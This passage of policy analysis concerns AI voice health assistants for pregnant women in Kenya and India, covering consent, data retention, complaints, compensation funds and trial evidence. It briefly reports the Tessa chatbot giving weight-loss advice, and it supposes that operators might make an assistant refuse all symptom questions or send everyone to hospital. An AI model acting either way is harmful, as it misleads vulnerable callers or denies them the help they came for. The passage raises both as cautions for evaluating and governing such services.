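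The WHO guidance calls for organisations to give users hard-to-miss warnings about foreseeable risks. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie adds that governments could require reminders that a machine produced the content. Warning the caller respects her, but it does not transfer the risk to her, because someone who can't recognise a wrong answer can't meaningfully agree to bear its consequences.

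Section 32 of Kenya's Digital Health Act lets a parent, guardian or "next friend" act for anyone who lacks the capacity to give "informed written consent". A careless reading could let a husband consent for a wife who can't write, though Parliament presumably had children and people with certain illnesses in mind. An operator should get the data protection authority to confirm that a recorded "yes" from the woman herself is enough.

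Consent to recording for safety should not cover other uses. Developers badly need health recordings in African languages, so operators will be tempted to reuse or sell recordings of their calls. The operator should ask for consent to those uses separately, after the caller has had her answer, and give her the same service if she refuses.

The operator needs the audio to settle a dispute, but the recording can endanger the caller. The operator should store phone numbers separately from recordings and log everyone who listens. Keeping recordings for a year is reasonable for most health calls, since harm from advice given early in pregnancy may not appear until the birth. However, if the recordings enter Kenya's national health information system, section 25 requires keeping them for at least 20 years, and a promise to delete them after one year would be false. Kenya Gazette's *The Digital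 Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (2025) also cover notification of health data breaches. If a caller shares a phone, a text message about a breach could expose them a second time.

In Kenya, a caller has a right to a copy of her health information, but section 36 requires her to request it in writing. The operator can have a nurse write the request for her. Before releasing the copy, the operator must be satisfied of the requester's identity under section 38. Having the phone is not enough, because a husband might call from it to find out what his wife had asked.

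### Complaints, suspension and public reporting

A caller should be able to complain by phone alone, by ringing the usual free number, pressing a key and speaking to a person who can find her recording, write down her account and read it back. She should also be able to complain through a relative or a CHW, but she should not have to rely on either, since the CHW may have repeated the wrong advice and the relative may own the phone. A village health committee could take complaints about CHWs and relatives.

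Most harmed callers will never complain, so the operator should open a case itself whenever a reviewer finds a critical error. The WHO guidance says organisations should disclose mistakes that have harmed users. The nurse who rings to correct the advice should also tell the caller how to claim compensation.

A named clinician should lead the service and have the power to stop it without asking the chief executive or the funder. The operator should give the clinician's name to the ministry and to anyone who complains. The board should be accountable for ensuring that the clinician has enough staff and money. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026) reports that Kenyan regulators already expect insurers' boards to be accountable for health data.

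In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after people who tried it reported that it was giving weight-loss advice. The association said it had not approved the generative AI that its software supplier had added, while the supplier said its contract allowed the change. Tessa's users could read its answers and post screenshots, but a woman who hears bad advice on a borrowed phone has no written record to share. The operator of a spoken service therefore can't wait for public complaints before suspending it.

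Suspending the assistant also deprives callers of advice that may usually be right. The clinical lead should therefore be able to suspend only one subject, language or software version. If the assistant mishandles headaches, it can still answer questions about vaccines. India's guidance includes a partial halt in its definition of a recall.

The operator should also publish its error rates, with the number of calls reviewed, how it chose them and separate results for each language. The WHO guidance recommends that governments require independent audits after a large release and publish the results by type of user. If only one operator publishes, it may look more dangerous than rivals that never checked for errors. The ministry should therefore require the same figures from every service and have them read out at CHW meetings and on local radio.

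### Whether strict liability would end free services

Under strict liability, the operator pays for harm from a wrong answer even if it took every reasonable precaution. The WHO guidance suggests that governments consider this standard for developers, providers and deployers of language models in health care. It acknowledges that the standard might discourage the use of more advanced models but might also stop organisations from releasing them before anyone has found the risks.

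Critics can reply that a free line has no income to pay damages. Insurers have little data for setting a premium, and one large award could close a service that helps thousands of women. A nurse on a helpline is normally liable only if she was negligent, so the rule for the assistant would be stricter even if it made fewer mistakes. Operators might also make the assistant refuse every question about symptoms or send every caller to hospital, since they would pay for a missed emergency but not for a needless journey.

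These are serious objections to unlimited damages, but they don't justify leaving the whole loss with the woman while users who aren't harmed pay nothing. A fund that pays fixed amounts without proof of fault would be better. Some countries have such funds for vaccine injuries, and the WHO guidance recommends that governments examine them for AI. Operators, suppliers and donors would pay into the fund, and a court could still order an operator that had ignored a known danger to pay more.

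The fund would need simple conditions. It could pay the woman who lost her baby if the recording showed that the assistant left out a required warning and a clinician confirmed that she had pre-eclampsia soon afterwards. She would not have to prove that going to the clinic would have saved the baby, which nobody can know. To discourage needless referrals, the fund could also pay the fares of women whom the assistant sent to hospital against its approved rules.

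The cost depends on how often the assistant does serious harm. Suppose the fund pays $5,000 per case and one answer in 100,000 leads to a payment. A service that answers 15,000 questions a day would have about 55 cases a year and owe about $274,000, or five cents a question. PATH reports that each use of the model in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics cost less than one cent, so five cents would be a noticeable expense, but a donor could plan for it. If one answer in 10,000 led to a payment, the cost would be 50 cents a question, which might well force the service to close. But at that rate the service would be seriously harming three people every two days, and its funders ought to learn that from the bill if they don't already know.

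## Measuring whether callers are better off

A compensation fund counts the women an assistant has seriously harmed, but not those it has helped, and it can't show how any of them would have fared without the assistant. Even correct advice may change nothing, because a woman told to go to a clinic today may not have the fare. The best way to find out whether callers are better off is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered the service. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the service is the likely cause.

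### What recorded and text messages changed

The trial of Kilkari, a service of recorded weekly calls in India, comes closest to testing a voice service for women with little schooling. LeFevre and colleagues enrolled 5,095 women in Madhya Pradesh and assigned 2,695 of them to receive up to 72 calls, averaging 77 seconds each, between mid-pregnancy and the child's first birthday. The other 2,400 received none. Interviewers reached 4,423 of the women after that birthday. In the table, relative risk is roughly the rate with Kilkari divided by the rate without it.

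| Outcome | With Kilkari | Without | Relative risk (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby had only breast milk for six months (main outcome) | 10.8% | 10.4% | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.23) |
| Couple used reversible contraception | 33.7% | 30.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Woman or husband was sterilised | 12.9% | 14.9% | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) |
| Baby had the vaccines due at ten weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.07) |
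| Mother breastfed immediately after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.00) |

Kilkari had no clear effect on its main outcome. 65% of women heard at least half the content of the calls that were answered, but 44% of the women in the trial changed their SIM card before the trial ended, which stopped the calls. Many also took "only breast milk" to mean that breast milk should be the baby's main food, so they saw no conflict in giving water or a herbal tonic as well.

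The result for contraception is more encouraging because the researchers had named it as an outcome in their published protocol, and family planning took up more of the calls than any other subject. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the researchers made more than a hundred comparisons, and about five of those would appear significant by chance.

LeFevre, Mendiratta and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, estimate that Kilkari saved 13,842 lives in 13 states. The estimate comes from a computer model that converts changes in behaviour into deaths avoided, not from a count of deaths. The researchers entered the trial's changes in contraception, sterilisation and vaccination. The inputs they list do not include the lower rate of immediate breastfeeding, although that difference was also statistically significant.

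The Kilkari researchers wrote that they expected no harm to anyone in the trial. This was reasonable for recordings that experts had approved, but it would not be for an assistant whose answers nobody checks before a caller hears them. A trial of such an assistant has to look for harm from the first day.

PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service, also answers questions. Vatsa and colleagues enrolled 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities and offered the service at half of them. They combined related outcomes into six scores and measured the differences between the two groups in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the women's scores vary.

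| Domain | Gain with PROMPTS (SD) |
|---|---|
| Newborn care | 0.09 |
| Knowledge | 0.08 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 |
| Routine care seeking | 0.07 |
| Content of check-ups after birth | 0.06 |
| Care seeking for danger signs | 0.04, but could be chance |

These gains are small. A rise of 0.08 SD would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Some of the changes behind the scores are easier to value. For example, the share of women who had the recommended number of check-ups after birth rose from 41% to 48%. That may well be worth the estimated 74 cents per woman.

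The result for danger signs matters most to a health line, but it is hard to interpret. The published counts imply that the researchers divided the number of women who sought care for a danger sign by all the women they interviewed. That would count a woman who had no danger sign the same as a woman who ignored one. The trial also tested the service as it was in 2021 and 2022, when it had no audio, and 95% of the women could read English or Swahili without difficulty. It provides little evidence about callers who can't read, or about the newer software.

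Noora Health, the nonprofit whose nurses answer questions on WhatsApp, also sends messages to families after a birth. *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices* (Johnston, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of these messages, including seven videos, at 24 hospitals in four Indian states. All the hospitals already taught families in person, so the trial measured what the messages added. Seven of 11 practices improved. For example, the share of mothers who held their babies skin to skin rose by 9.2 percentage points. Exclusive breastfeeding did not clearly change.

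Mothers at the hospitals that offered the messages were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to report complications of their own. The messages described warning signs, so these mothers may have recognised more problems. Their hospital admissions did not clearly rise, which fits that explanation, but only about 1% of mothers were admitted, too few to confirm it or rule it out. If an assistant teaches danger signs, a rise in reported problems will be similarly hard to interpret, because it could mean that callers are recognising more problems, as intended, or that the assistant is harming them.

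All the households in this trial owned a smartphone. Only 44% of the mothers offered the messages recalled seeing any, and 16% of those recalled asking a question. The trial therefore provides evidence about sending advice but very little about answering questions.

### What trials of AI have found

The largest trial of a language model in primary care in Africa took place at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, after the review of patient records there. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A randomly chosen group of the officers had a newer version of the tool, which read their notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

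The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

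The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics did worse whoever treated them, the raw rates would be misleading. Either result could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and they conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

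Doctors who reviewed 2,000 records rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Better decisions may take longer than two weeks to improve health, or may make little difference when most patients recover anyway. An operator whose assistant scores well on written answers should expect a similar gap between those scores and improvements in callers' health.

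The Penda result applies poorly to a health line. A caller has no clinician to reject bad advice, but she may gain more from good advice. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment and women attending routine antenatal visits, so it left out many problems that callers raise.

Jha and colleagues randomly assigned 14,961 users to MATRI, the WhatsApp maternal health assistant that mothers use directly, and 15,038 to the older service with scripted replies. Over 14 days, 21.4% of the MATRI group and 20.2% of the other group sent a substantive message. Those who did wrote more to MATRI, so its group averaged 1.14 messages per assigned user, 1.57 times the other group's average of 0.73. The ratio was about the same for messages about a specific symptom.

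The number of messages measures use, not health, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. More questions about symptoms mean more chances to send a woman to a clinic in time, but also more chances to reassure her wrongly. If both services gave the same share of harmful answers, the one with 1.57 times as many messages would give about 1.57 times as many harmful answers. Users may also write more because the first reply did not help.

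No published trial appears to have tested whether a voice assistant that composes its own answers improves mothers' health. PATH's trial of the CHEWA hotline in Nigeria involves health workers, and The George Institute's *SMARThealth ChatGPT* describes a chatbot for India's community health workers, with spoken questions and answers planned in Hindi and Telugu. The institute has collected feedback from these workers but describes no trial with mothers. Jha and colleagues mention a separate, ethically approved trial of MATRI, but MATRI uses written messages.

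### Why trials rarely settle safety

Severe harm is rare, so a trial needs a great many women to detect a change in it. If the rate is *p*₁ without the service and *p*₂ with it, the number of women needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one when there is none.

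| Severe outcome without the service | With the service | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 430,000 |

A trial as large as Kilkari's could therefore barely detect a service that doubled a 1% risk. It would probably miss a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, or 200 more women with severe outcomes per 100,000 who had the service.

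Two features of real trials increase the sample sizes needed. When researchers assign whole clinics instead of individual women, women at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With about 150 women per clinic and the degree of similarity assumed, both taken from the PROMPTS trial, the sample needed rises from 43,000 to about 108,000 women per group. Low use has an even larger effect. If only one in five women offered an assistant uses it, a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% among users becomes a rise from 1.0% to 1.04% in the whole group. Detecting that would take nearly a million women per group, even if women were assigned individually.

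In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the 95% range ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, while its discussion warns that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety. The warning is the better guide, because detecting modest changes in such rare events would, according to the paper, take more than 100,000 patients.

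An operator that wants to claim its assistant is no more dangerous than the alternative should decide before the trial how much extra harm would be unacceptable. Otherwise, it could run a small trial, find no significant difference and advertise the result as proof of safety. If the underlying rate of harm is 1%, a trial would need about 31,000 women per group to rule out an increase of 0.2 percentage points or more, before allowing for clustering by clinic or low use of the assistant.

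Large services have enough users for a large trial. PROMPTS had enrolled more than 750,000 women before its trial began. A three-minute call to each of 86,000 women would take about 4,300 hours, which a national programme could manage. But women who are hard to reach need many more calls, and the operator may replace the model before the results arrive. The Penda trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and its results came out in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. A large trial is still worth running on a national service, but it can't replace daily review.

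### What to measure instead

Smaller trials can measure the steps between an answer and its effect on health. These steps happen often enough to compare, and a failure at any of them can leave a woman without care.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask what she will do, then ask about specific exceptions | She repeats the words but interprets them differently |
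| Action taken | Ring two days later and ask what she did, took or gave the baby | She gives the answer she thinks the interviewer wants |
| Delay to care | Count the hours from the first symptom to an examination | A woman who notices a symptom sooner seems to have waited longer |
| Wrongly reassured | A clinician asks about her symptoms afresh and finds that she needs care but plans to wait | The clinician can't measure her blood pressure by phone |

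The wording of survey questions can affect the results more than the service does. An earlier national survey had found that 58% of babies in Madhya Pradesh were exclusively breastfed. When the Kilkari team also asked whether the baby had ever had water, honey, tea or a herbal tonic, the figure fell to about 10%. Similarly, many callers will say yes to "Did you follow the advice?" just to be polite. Asking which clinic they went to, and on what day, makes a merely polite answer harder to give.

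Interviewers should also ask both groups about symptoms in everyday words, such as "a headache that did not go away", rather than about "danger signs" or "complications", because the assistant may have taught one group what those terms mean. This won't fully remove the problem, since women who have learned to watch for headaches will remember more of them.

A trial should count wrongly reassured callers separately because an average can hide them. Suppose each group has 1,000 women with danger signs. Without the assistant, 300 of them decide to wait. With it, 200 do, but 40 of those 200 would have gone to a clinic if the assistant had not told them to rest. The average would show that 100 fewer women waited, which is a real benefit, but not that the assistant kept 40 women from going to a clinic.

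To find out whether a call changed a caller's plans, the operator could ask a sample of callers at the start, "If nobody had answered, what would you do today?", unless the caller has already mentioned an emergency. After the call, an interviewer asks what she now plans to do. If she had planned to seek care but now plans to wait, a clinician should ring her at once, take her symptoms again and correct the advice if it was wrong. Her answer to the first question is only a guess about what she would have done, but it is better evidence than someone else's guess.

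A trial measuring these outcomes needs far fewer women. Detecting a fall in the share who decide to wait from 30% to 20% takes about 290 women with danger signs in each group. If one woman in ten has a danger sign during the trial, the researchers need to enrol about 2,900 per group, plus an allowance for clustering. That is close to the size of the Kilkari trial. But a shorter delay helps a woman only if the clinic can treat her, so the researchers should also record whether she received the treatment she needed.

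Evaluators should also count needless journeys and what each one cost the family, because an assistant that sent every caller to hospital would score very well if they measured only delays in reaching care.

### Choosing the comparison group

To measure whether callers are better off, the operator must first specify what the health line is being compared with. A ministry deciding whether to pay for a health line at all should compare it with the care women already have. In much of India, that care includes Kilkari and a community health worker, so researchers should not withhold either from the comparison group to make the assistant look better.

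If recorded messages are already available, the ministry also needs to know what the assistant's composed answers add. A third group could have a menu of recorded answers to the most common questions, with a nurse for everything else. If those women did as well as the ones with the assistant, the menu would be the better choice, because the assistant would add a risk of harm without any extra benefit.

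Readers can easily mistake a comparison with an existing service for a comparison with no service. MATRI's 1.57 is relative to an older chatbot that could not handle many questions. Noora Health's gains came on top of teaching in hospital, so the same messages might have a larger or smaller effect where nobody teaches families.

Rawat (2026), in *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*, describes a study with a weaker comparison. Several of the organisations behind MATRI are offering a WhatsApp chatbot across up to ten districts, and had enrolled 201,813 women by August 2025. The researchers will compare care before and after its introduction, with final results due in 2027. They acknowledge that the lack of randomisation limits what they can conclude. If the government opens new clinics or improves its ambulances in the same years, it will be hard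 to tell which change helped.

A gradual launch is an easy way around this. The Assam project planned to start with five facilities, expand to three districts and then reach ten. If an operator randomly chooses which districts go first, the later ones can serve as a comparison while they wait, and nobody has to go without the service permanently. This works only if the operator keeps to the order, even when a local official asks to move up the list.

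Randomly assigning whole villages or clinics is usually better than assigning individual women, because women share phones and pass on advice. Some advice will still spread between groups. In the PROMPTS trial, most facilities were at least ten kilometres from the next one, yet 9% of women in the comparison group said they had received pregnancy messages. Researchers should ask about this exposure but still analyse each woman in the group she was randomly assigned to. Comparing callers with non-callers would mislead, since women often call because something is already wrong.

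### Women who stop answering

Follow-up surveys may miss the women an assistant has harmed, because a woman who has died can't answer a call and one whose baby has died may not want to. In the Noora Health trial, more than a third of the mothers did not complete the follow-up survey. Johnston and colleagues found that loss to follow-up was more common in poorer households and among families whose newborn had been readmitted to hospital.

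A trial can give a misleading result even if it loses contact with the same number of women in each group. Suppose it enrols 1,000 women per group and reaches 900, of whom nine in each group have had a severe outcome, so the service looks harmless. If five of the 100 missing women in the assistant's group had a severe outcome, and only one of the 100 in the other group did, the true rates are 1.4% and 1.0%. That difference of 0.4 percentage points is twice what a trial with 43,000 women per group is designed to detect.

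The Penda team lost touch with only 90 patients, about 1%, by calling persistently. Staff who did not know which patients' clinicians had the tool called on days 3 and 14, then tried again every day if nobody answered. Kilkari's system needed an average of seven calls to reach its poorest subscribers but four to reach better-off ones, which suggests that a team that gave up after four would lose mostly poor women.

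Repeated calls will not be enough to reach callers who use borrowed phones. When a woman joins the trial, the researchers should ask for her village, a second number and the name of someone she trusts to tell them where she is. If calls fail, a person from outside the health line should visit her. If visiting every missing woman would cost too much, the team can choose 30 of every 100 at random and make every effort to find them. In the analysis, each woman found then represents about three of the missing women.

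The visitor must also be ready to hear that the woman or her baby has died. In the PROMPTS trial, interviewers offered women who had lost a pregnancy or a baby the choice of a shorter survey or none, and told them how to reach a counsellor. The survey planned in Assam excludes women who had a loss or severe complications during childbirth. Sparing them a long interview is kind, but the researchers still need to record what happened to them, from clinic registers or a community health worker if necessary. Otherwise, the chatbot's results would include only women whose births had gone reasonably well.
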